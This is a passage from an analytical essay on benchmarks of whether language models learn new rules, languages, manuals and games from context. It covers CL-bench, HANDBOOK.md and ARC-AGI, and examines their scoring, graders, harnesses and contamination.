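Linguistics olympiads are competitions in which students figure out how an unfamiliar language works from a few translated examples. *UNVEILING* (2025) gives a simple puzzle in Spanish. If *ventana roja* means "red window", *ventana azul* means "blue window" and *manzana azul* means "blue apple", then *manzana roja* must mean "red apple". These puzzles test learning from demonstration, so a high score would not show that a model can learn from a grammar book.

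LINGOLY, a benchmark with 1,133 problems from 90 British olympiad puzzles, shows why memorisation is a problem here too. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that LINGOLY's creators found that models outperformed people on several types of puzzle but still struggled to reason in several steps when they could not rely on memory. Some of the puzzles use well-known languages such as Italian. A later version, LingOly-TOO, disguises the languages. According to *Think Fast* (2026), experts designed spelling changes for each language that make it look new but keep the puzzle's logic.

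Reasoning models don't always do better on tasks like these. *LingGym* (2025) tested models on material from reference grammars. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, scored highest at about 81%, but the other reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. Asking models to write out their reasoning didn't clearly help either.

### Programming languages

A programming language is easier to test than a human one, because the tester can run the model's program and see whether it works. The tester still has to establish that the language is unfamiliar to the model. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a specialised language for manipulating algebraic formulas. On one set of tasks, no model could write a valid program without documentation, not even GLM-5.2, which has 756 billion weights. On another set of 32 tasks, GLM-5.2 completed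 40.6% without documentation and the newer GLM-5.3 completed 46.9%. A stricter check using FORM itself confirmed that the models could really do some of the tasks in the second set.

According to the paper, the first set relied on idioms specific to FORM, while the second was closer to general symbolic programming. GLM-5.2 therefore appeared to have no knowledge of FORM on the first set but to be fairly capable on the second. This means an untaught score on one set of tasks can't serve as the baseline for a taught score on another.

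*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes a system that learns an unfamiliar programming language while solving problems in it. The model can look through the manual's table of contents, open a section or search by meaning. It can also run code to test its understanding and revise its answer. A programmer would learn in a similar way, but this mixes learning from instruction with learning by trial and error, because the model may learn something from an error message that it missed in the manual. To measure what the manual contributed, a tester could run the system with both the manual and the ability to run code, then with only the manual, and then with only the ability to run code.

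## Teaching rules, procedures and facts in the prompt

A new employee who reads the company's refund policy, or an engineer who reads the manual for a new machine, has to apply the text to cases it doesn't mention. CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University released in February, tests whether language models can do the same. It covers far more varied material than the grammar-book tests. Snorkel AI's similarly named *Continual Learning Bench* is a different test, which measures whether a system improves over a series of tasks.

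### What CL-bench contains

The benchmark has 500 contexts. Each is one or more texts containing everything a model needs for the tasks about it. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no questions that each check one aspect of an answer. They spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The average prompt has about 10,400 tokens and the longest has 65,000, which is well within the context window of a current model.

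| Category | Examples of the material | Tasks | Rubrics per task | Average solved by ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | A fictional legal system, a new financial instrument | 663 | 16.7 | 18% |
| Rule system application | A new game, an invented programming language | 566 | 14.6 | 17% |
| Procedural task execution | A product manual, a workflow for organising a conference | 471 | 20.1 | 19% |
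| Empirical discovery and simulation | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field, a simulated world | 199 | 13.7 | 12% |

The first three categories mostly test learning from explanation, because the text states the rules or the method. In the fourth, the model often has to find a rule in data, which is closer to learning from demonstration.

The experts made the material new in three ways. They invented some of it, such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country. They altered real material, for example by changing a historical event or a scientific definition. They also used real material that is obscure or very recent, such as the manual of a newly released product.

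Altered material, like the flipped labels described earlier, is the best check against recall. Recent material is the weakest, because a product manual that was new in 2025 may be in the training data of a model released a year later. Anyone can download the whole benchmark, so developers may since have trained models on the invented material too.

To check that the tasks depend on their contexts, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts. It solved 0.9% of them. Testers would need to repeat this check on every later model.

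### The drone manual

One published example gives the model documentation for a drone delivery service called SkyNet Logistics. The documentation lists commands for navigation, cargo handling and safety. The model has to turn an operator's requests into strict pseudocode (a program-like list of commands) and explain its choices. Its instructions require it to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented commands.

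The operator asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 with drone D-998 in gusting wind. He also tells the model to skip the safety checks with force_launch_override(), a command that does not exist. The model should reject this command and write a legal flight plan, which must include Safety_request_airspace(), the documented command for requesting airspace.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejected the invented command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request and never specified drone D-998 or Sector 4. The answer passed two of the four rubrics in this simplified version of the task, so it counted as a failure.

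Gemini failed to apply the manual when it left out the airspace request, and a trainee who did the same would not yet have learned the procedure. It also left out the drone's number and the destination, but that looks more like a slip, since both were in the operator's request. The part that Gemini got right required little learning, because a model can reject a command just by checking whether the manual lists it.

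### How the models did

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2025, with their reasoning modes switched on, and averaged three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. The ten models averaged 17.2%, which was also the score of Tencent's own model, HY 2.0.

The contexts therefore raised GPT-5.1's score by about 23 points. Dou and colleagues stress how low the scores are, but they also see an early ability to learn from context, since the tasks include applying the law of an invented country. The results fit both readings, because GPT-5.1 could learn new material well enough to solve some demanding tasks, but not reliably.

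The newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, 5.6 percentage points less than GPT-5.1. It tended to lose track of chains of cause and effect in long contexts and to break explicit constraints in the text. A model that is newer or does better on other tests therefore doesn't necessarily learn better from a text.

The models solved about 12% of tasks in the fourth category, roughly six percentage points less than in the other three. Dou and colleagues say this is because induction, or finding a rule in data, is harder than applying a stated rule. Their more detailed results only partly support this explanation. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score. The models did worse on observational data and on simulated environments, where most scored below 11%. The prompts in this category are also the longest on average, and models did worse with long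 contexts throughout the benchmark.

Even within law, the form of the material affected the results. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks in which they had to find and apply provisions in a set of regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. They did much worse when they had to weigh evidence and advise a client on a legal dispute, with a difference of more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. Most models also solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. The models were therefore best at using a text as a reference work, which is useful but is only a small part of learning law.

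More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 went from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort. Kimi K2 improved the most, by an average of 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing and got worse on some kinds of task. Accuracy varied more with context length. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those over 32,000. Longer texts may come with harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause. But a large context window does not guarantee that a model can learn from everything in it.

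These scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Developers can submit new results to a public leaderboard, which the benchmark's creators maintain and Epoch AI uses for its charts. A separate tracker, LLM Stats' *CL-bench*, listed only MiniMax M3 in June 2026, with a score of 20.5%, which was below GPT-5.1's score from February.

### What the strict pass mark does to the scores

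A task on CL-bench has 16.6 rubrics on average, and an answer counts only if it passes all of them. An answer that passes 16 out of 17 scores the same as one that passes none. This makes sense for planning a drone flight, since a plan without permission to fly is useless even if the rest of it is good. But it makes the scores hard to interpret as a measure of how much a model has learned.

Suppose that a model passes each rubric with the same probability p, that the rubrics are independent of each other, and that every task has 16.6 of them. The share of tasks it solves is then p multiplied by itself 16.6 times, or p^16.6. For GPT-5.1,

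p = 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.917.

GPT-5.1 would need to pass about 92% of the rubrics to solve 23.7% of the tasks. The same calculation gives these figures for other scores:

| Tasks solved | Rubrics passed, if independent |
|---|---|
| 0.9% (GPT-5.1 without the contexts) | 75% |
| 13.2% (DeepSeek V3.2) | 89% |
| 17.2% (average of ten models) | 90% |
| 23.7% (GPT-5.1) | 92% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

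If the assumptions held, the best and worst models would differ by only about three points in the rubrics they passed, although one solved nearly twice as many tasks as the other. A model could also raise its score from 23.7% to 50% by being slightly more careful, without learning any better.

The first row is more surprising, because a model that passed three quarters of the rubrics without the contexts would still solve fewer than 1% of the tasks. GPT-5.1's score of 0.9% shows that it could almost never produce a complete answer without the contexts, but not that it knew almost none of what the rubrics check. Some rubrics concern only the form of an answer, and one published rubric requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, which a model might already know.

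But the rubrics are probably far from independent. A model that misunderstands a central rule will fail every rubric that depends on it, and an early mistake in a calculation makes the later steps wrong. Some tasks are also much harder than others, so failures are likely to cluster in the harder ones. If GPT-5.1 had passed every rubric on the 23.7% of tasks it solved and half of them on the rest, it would have passed only 62% of rubrics overall.

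The number of rubrics per task also varies, from a few to 114. A model is more likely to give a perfect answer when a task has few rubrics, so this variation raises the share of tasks it solves. If half the tasks had 5 rubrics and half had 28, a model could solve 23.7% of the tasks by passing about 86% of the rubrics, even if passing one rubric were independent of passing another.

Results reported in May 2026 allow a rough check of whether rubrics are passed independently. A results tracker, Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, lists a system built on GPT-5 mini that solved 14% of its tasks and had a "rubric accuracy" of 54.5%. If that means the share of rubrics passed, it is far below the 89% expected under independence. At the average of 16.6 rubrics per task, the system would have missed about nine on a typical failed task, compared with about two if rubrics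 were independent.

On this evidence, most of the system's failures were not near misses, and the strict pass mark was not the main reason for its low score. But GPT-5 mini is a small model, and the test may have used only a sample of CL-bench, since all six systems listed have solve rates that are multiples of 2%, as they would with 50 tasks. For a leading model, the most useful figures would be the shares of rubrics it passed with and without the contexts.

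### Format errors and failures to learn

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored relevant context, 61.5% misused context, 35.3% had the wrong format and 1.4% were refusals. The total exceeds 100% because an answer can have several types of error. Models with higher scores ignored less of the context, but all ten models misused it in at least 60% of their failures. The better models therefore seem to use more of the context without applying it much more accurately.

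A wrong format is sometimes a failure to learn. If a manual teaches an invented programming language, the format is part of the lesson, and a model that writes invalid commands has not learned the language. But if the instructions ask for a summary of under 200 words and the model writes 230, the error is not a failure to learn the new material, because keeping to a word limit is a skill the model already had. A tester could separate these cases by setting the same format requirement for familiar material. If the model also writes 230 words when asked to summarize the French Revolution in under 200, it has a general problem with following instructions.

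Format errors can explain only part of GPT-5.1's published failure rate of 76.3%. If every answer with a format error had been otherwise perfect, ignoring format would have raised the model's score by about 27 points, to about 51%, and it would still have failed about half the tasks for other reasons. The real effect is probably smaller, because many of these answers probably also ignored or misused the context.

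### The grader and the missing human score

GPT-5.1 graded all the answers, including its own. To check for bias, Dou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max grade answers, and each agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. Human annotators reviewed 100 of GPT-5.1's verdicts and found more than 90% accurate.

These checks are weaker evidence than they appear. If the 90% refers to verdicts on whole tasks, a grader that failed every answer would agree with GPT-5.1 about 83% of the time, because the average model fails that share of tasks. The annotators also saw GPT-5.1's verdict and its reasons, which may have influenced them.

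Strict scoring also magnifies a grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of the rubrics and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 15% of perfect answers, so no model could score much above 85%. These mistakes probably affect the ranking of models less than their scores, since every model had the same grader. Later scores are comparable only if the grader stays the same, and the instructions in Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family* still make GPT-5.1 the default grader, at low reasoning effort.

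Dou and colleagues did not test any people. The experts who wrote the contexts already know the answers, and people outside a field may lack the background to follow the material. Dou and colleagues suggest giving novices a fixed time to study each context, but leave this for later work.

Without a human score, nobody can tell how far 23.7% is below human performance. People also forget details and overlook instructions. Someone who met each requirement 95% of the time would solve only about 43% of the tasks, if the requirements were independent. CL-bench can therefore show that a model learns from a text and how it compares with other models, but not yet whether the model meets a definition of AGI based on human ability.

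### Letting the model study first

The models in these tests read a context and answered straight away. A person with a difficult manual would probably take notes and try some practice questions first. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, let models prepare in a similar way. In their method, Ctx2Skill, a model writes itself a guide to the context, with no change to its weights and no help from a person.

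One copy of a model, the Challenger, reads the context and writes practice tasks with rubrics. A second copy, the Reasoner, tries to solve the tasks using its current guide, and a third, the Judge, marks each rubric as passed or failed. Other copies then look for what the failed answers have in common and add the missing rules or procedures to the Reasoner's guide. When the Reasoner solves the tasks easily, these copies revise the Challenger's notes to make the next tasks harder.

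After several rounds, the Challenger may write very odd tasks, and the guide may fill up with advice that helps only with those. The method therefore keeps the guide from every round and tests them all again on a set of hard practice tasks and a set of easy ones. It chooses the guide with the highest value of

(hard tasks solved + 1) / (hard tasks + 1) × (easy tasks solved + 1) / (easy tasks + 1).

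Suppose there are five hard tasks and five easy ones. With an early guide, the model solves two hard tasks and all five easy ones, so the guide's value is 3/6 × 6/6 = 0.5. With a later guide, it solves three hard tasks but only two easy ones, which gives 4/6 × 3/6 = 0.33. The method keeps the early guide because the later one leads to one more hard task solved but three fewer easy ones.

The finished guide goes into the prompt together with the original context. On CL-bench it produced these results:

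| Model | Without a guide | With a guide | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% | 5.4 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 25.8% | 4.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 3.2 points |

GPT-5.1's starting score of 21.1% is lower than the 23.7% that Dou and colleagues reported, but almost the same as the 21.2% they measured at low reasoning effort. The improvement from the guide should therefore be measured from 21.1%, not from the best score in the original study.

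The guide contains nothing the model could not have found in the context, so some of the original failures must have come from how the model studied the text, not from a fixed limit on what it could learn. The improvements are modest, though, and GPT-5.1 still failed nearly three quarters of the tasks. One likely reason is that the same model writes the practice tasks, the rubrics and the guide. If it misunderstands a rule in the context, it may write a rubric that rewards the misunderstanding.

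The harness can also make a large difference. The six systems that Wizwand lists all use GPT-5 mini, but they solved between 12% and 26% of the tasks. This range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of Dou's ten models, although the small number of tasks may explain part of it. A claim that a model can or can't learn from a text should specify the harness and how long the model had to study.

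### Group chats and company handbooks

People also have to learn facts from material that wasn't written to teach. *CL-bench Life* (2026), by many of the researchers behind CL-bench, has 405 tasks based on everyday records such as group chats, personal notes and fitness logs. In one, members of a book club discuss a "fancy" dinner in November. They change the date and venue several times, and some have conflicting conditions. The model has to work out the final plan, who is coming, and whether the plan suits what the group said it wanted.

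The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. The scoring again uses rubrics, averaging 13.2 per task. The models often confused the people in group chats and misunderstood who was referring to whom. Unlike on CL-bench, context length was not strongly related to success, so the tasks seem to be difficult mostly because the material is disordered.

These results matter for an assistant that has to understand its user's life, but they are only indirect evidence about teaching, because the book club's members are not explaining a task. A model that fails to work out where they will eat might still learn a procedure well from a clear description.

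HANDBOOK.md is closer to teaching at work, and it has scores for much newer models. The data company Surge AI uses it to test whether an AI agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, can follow a 100-page company handbook. Each task has its own simulated workplace, and the tasks cover five areas of business. On 28 November 2026, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page showed Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first at 52.3%. Five days earlier, Surge AI had listed Grok 4.7 at 44.0%, Gemini 4 Argon at 36.6% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 33.9%. Each list had only six models, and neither included GPT-6 Astra.

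The leading agents of late 2026 therefore still failed nearly half of the tasks. Reading a long handbook seems to require more than the ability to follow complicated instructions. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon scored 70.9% and 70.3% on another Surge AI test, which involves instructions that depend on each other. But on HANDBOOK.md, Carbon scored 49.8%, about 13 points more than Argon. The difference might come from how well they learn from a long text or from how well they use the tools.

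HANDBOOK.md and CL-bench use different tasks and scoring, so scores of 52.3% on the first and 23.7% on the second don't show that models became twice as good at learning. The HANDBOOK.md leaderboard also has no scores for agents without the handbook. Many companies have similar policies, so an agent might handle some requests correctly just by following common business practice.

### A teacher who answers

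All of these tests use a fixed text, whereas a human teacher can notice what a pupil has misunderstood, answer questions and explain something another way. In CL-bench, 51.1% of the tasks belong to a series in which later tasks depend on earlier ones, somewhat like a lesson. But the earlier turns are part of the prompt, and nobody responds to the model's mistakes. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that learning in practice often involves correcting misunderstandings over a long conversation, and that their benchmark does not measure this.

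A model might do better with a teacher, because many of its errors are easy to point out. Someone who saw Gemini's drone plan could ask whether the flight had permission to use the airspace. Gemini might then add the missing command to request permission, but this would not show that it had learned to include it. The tester would have to ask it to plan a different delivery, with no hint, and see whether the new plan included the command.

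The tester would also need to separate the value of a teacher's responses from the value of extra explanation. One way is to teach the card game Corvo to three copies of the same model. The first copy gets only the rules. The second gets the rules and a transcript of a lesson the teacher gave another pupil. The third gets the rules and a live lesson of about the same length. All three then answer the same new questions without help.

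Suppose the copies score 40%, 48% and 60%. The transcript adds 8 points, possibly because of its extra explanations and examples. The live lesson adds another 12, which suggests that the model benefited from asking its own questions and having its own mistakes corrected. If the second and third copies had scored the same, the teacher's responses would have helped no more than a longer text.

The teacher must not see the final questions, or the lesson may give away the answers. It also helps to write down in advance what the teacher may do, because the teacher's method affects what is being tested. If the teacher only marks answers right or wrong, the test is closer to one of learning from exploration. If the teacher restates the rule after every mistake, it tests learning from explanation, and playing a sample round adds a demonstration.

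## Giving a new task without explaining it

Unlike tests that give the model a grammar book, manual or company handbook, the ARC-AGI tests deliberately leave the task unexplained. They are probably the best-known tests of whether AI systems can learn new tasks. Chollet created the first one in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test learning from demonstration, while ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from exploration.

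### Grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows an input and the output that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce its output with every cell correct.

One puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, which Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) describe in *PotARCin*, uses grids of three by three cells. Each row of the input has one grey cell, and each row of the output has a single colour. A version with made-up colours could look like this, where ■ is the grey cell:

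| | Example 1 | Example 2 | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | □ □ ■ → green | ■ □ □ → red | □ ■ □ → ? |
| Middle row | □ ■ □ → yellow | □ ■ □ → yellow | □ □ ■ → ? |
| Bottom row | ■ □ □ → red | ■ □ □ → red | □ □ ■ → ? |

The first example fits at least two rules, since either the height of a row or the position of its grey cell could decide its colour. In the second example the top row turns red instead of green, which rules out height. So a grey cell on the left makes the row red, one in the middle makes it yellow and one on the right makes it green. The answer is a yellow row above two green ones.

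If the tester had stated that rule, there would have been almost nothing left to do, because nearly all the difficulty lies in finding it. As with the linguistics-olympiad puzzles, a high score is therefore not direct evidence that a system can learn from an explanation.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules, which often involve several steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first test and about five minutes for one from the second. The foundation tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 people with no special training to make sure people could solve all of them.

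### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. An AI model gets a short prompt that includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

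Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that random play would rarely solve a level.

To measure human performance, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, with about 20 minutes to finish it. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that a few people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

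The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it represents a typical successful player. If an even number of people completed the level, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts.

If the baseline is h actions and the AI completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

(h / a)².

If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 30, it scores (20/30)², or 44%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that beats the baseline can score up to 115%. The foundation stops the AI on any level after it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline.

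Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, for the game. The overall score is the average over all games.

The score depends on how much experience a system needs, which is also one of the terms in Chollet's formula. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only moves in the game count, so a model can reason between them for any length of time without penalty. The score also doesn't account for what the system knew beforehand.

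An AI can score about 50% overall in different ways. One that completed every level with 1.4 times as many actions as the human baseline would score about 51%, and one that matched the baseline in half the games and made no progress in the rest would score 50%. The foundation found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to solve games but waste many moves. A middling score for a leading model is therefore more likely to come from games it never worked out than from inefficient play.

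### How quickly the scores rose

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Best commercial model | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Best system built around a commercial model | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
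| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scores for December 2025 come from ARC Prize's review of that year's competition, and those for July from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 also scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the first two tests can no longer separate the leading models by much. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost entirely unsolved to mostly solved in under six months.

The competition results improved too. ARC Prize announced the 2026 winners on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The best entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. These systems are open source and can run offline. But the entrants built them for these tests, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than those of a general-purpose commercial model.

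### Two scores for the same model

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two main scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness.

The "Standard" harness is the same for every company's models. It carries the model's reply over from one turn to the next, so the model can leave notes for itself, but it drops the hidden reasoning behind the reply. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress the conversation when it gets long, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

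Someone learning Corvo by trial and error might have to work out the rule about sevens again if she forgot everything after each round except what she had written on a card, and had written only that she lost. Astra's notes were good. In one game, it recorded in its own shorthand which cells to click to rotate a part or change its length. But it still did much worse when it could keep only its notes.

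| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. What the model could keep between steps affected its score more than how much it reasoned at each step. With reasoning off, it had little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain may have come from how the harness handled the conversation.

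OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Chollet told The Decoder that general settings are fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He still ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format.

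An early experiment shows why he drew the line there. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while working with a few of the public games. On a variant of a game outside that group, Opus scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. When a harness contains strategies that people worked out, those people have done some of the learning for the model.

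The Duke result also bears on a dispute about why models fail. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, a model may score low because it had trouble seeing the screen, even if it could learn the game. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, because the Duke harness let Opus solve a game from the same kind of grid data. But one harness that works on some games doesn't show that perception isn't the problem in others.

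The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, because every model can play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The 99.9% figure is more informative for judging whether a system that people can use can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, because the developer's own features are part of that system. The conditions behind that figure are also closer to those of the human players, who didn't lose their train of thought after every move.

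Scores from the two harnesses should not be compared. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times as high.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. In games of this kind, it learned from less experience than the typical successful player. This is strong evidence that it learned by exploring within a session. Faisal reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, also with a provider adapter, so this version of the test can measure little further improvement.

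### Practice on similar puzzles

A model can do well on a new puzzle because it has practised on thousands like it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, then check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, a private test puzzle may be new to the model but very similar to puzzles it has already solved.

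The foundation's evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI data uses a number for each colour, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI, so the model's training data must have included this colour code. This is good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much the model was trained on such puzzles or how much that raised its score. Some competitors train for the test openly, including the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which trained a small model on artificial puzzles.

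Chollet's formula would count this practice as prior knowledge, but a percentage score doesn't adjust for it. A model that has solved a million grid puzzles and a person who has never seen one get the same score for the same answers.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for in this way. The foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private, and most of the private games work differently and are harder. The designers also rejected games that were too similar to each other. But a developer could still generate thousands of other games and train a model to explore them. ARC Prize doesn't report whether OpenAI did this with Astra.

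Practice at exploring would be less of a problem than practice on near-copies of the test, because Astra would still have had to learn the rules of each private game for itself. But it would weaken the argument that Astra can explore equally well outside grid games, such as in an unfamiliar computer program or a new workplace.

### Using a rule in other ways

A tester can also ask for other uses of the grey-cell rule, as with Corvo earlier. *PotARCin*, which appeared in September 2026, does this with 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. After seeing the usual examples, the model has to use the rule in five ways:

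| Test | What the model has to do | An example with the grey cells |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | The program colours each row by the position of its grey cell |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair in which a grey cell on the left gives a green row |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a new input and colour its output correctly |
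| Editing | Repair a faulty pair without changing too much of it | Turn the wrongly green row red |
| Inversion | Find an input that would give a certain output | For red, green, green, put the grey cells left, right, right |

Beger and colleagues compared each model's score on the ordinary puzzles with the share of puzzles on which it passed all five tests.

| Model | Ordinary puzzle | All five tests |
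|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84–89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84–89% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |

Claude and Gemini did about equally well on the ordinary puzzles, but Gemini passed all five tests far more often. Kimi had the lowest score on the ordinary puzzles but matched Claude on the five tests. So the usual ARC-AGI score is a poor guide to which model can use a rule most flexibly.

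Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 88% of the time would pass all five on only 53% of puzzles if the results were independent. Beger and colleagues found that models tended to pass or fail several tests on the same puzzle, and every model passed all five 7 to 18.5 percentage points more often than if the results had been independent. Given this range, Kimi must have averaged over 70% on the five tests, better than its 63% on the ordinary puzzles. Its drop to 39% therefore doesn't mean that it was worse at using rules in other ways.

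Some of the failures also came from unreliability. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it ten more times with new material. It failed at least once on 15 of them. In a separate comparison on 20 such puzzles, giving the model each of the five tests once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while giving it one test five times exposed a failure 20.2% of the time. Varying the test exposes more failures, but most of the effect comes from testing more than once.

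Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program for a rule but failed another test on the same puzzle. The wrong answer agreed with the model's program only 21.1% of the time, which they take as evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a wrong answer breaks the true rule, so it will almost always disagree with a correct program. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its earlier program. The result shows that a model can find a rule on one occasion and miss or misapply it on another, which is less surprising than contradicting itself within one conversation.

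The researchers then made 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, that no model could have trained on. They estimate that these puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. The models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of the new puzzles. They wrote a correct program for 6% to 25% and solved the inversion test for 29% to 71%. The new puzzles are probably harder than the old ones, so the drop in scores can't all be due to unfamiliarity. But the drop is still a reason to distrust high scores on the public puzzles.

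Nobody has shown how well people would do on P-ARC. Two or three of the researchers' colleagues tried the ordinary version of each puzzle, and only one of them had to get it right. Some puzzles may also allow more than one rule. For example, an older program for generating versions of the grey-cell puzzle makes wider grids with three regions. This fits the original examples, but few solvers would guess it. When the researchers tested the models' programs on broader versions like this, accuracy fell to about 3%. The main results don't use such versions, but a model can still lose points for a reasonable rule that the researchers didn't intend.

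The five models are also older than the ones with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores, and most ran with little reasoning. *PotARCin* therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would fail in the same way. Its results still show that passing each kind of test once doesn't establish that a system has learned a rule.

### Cost, and the limits of the games

Spending more can sometimes raise a system's score. In December 2025 the competition winner got 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle, the best commercial model got 37.6% at $2.20, and the best system overall got 54% at $30. The best system solved a little over twice as many puzzles as the competition winner, at 150 times the price per puzzle. But Astra's higher-scoring run was cheaper than its lower-scoring one. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the other run scored 62.7% for about $26,000.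 ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

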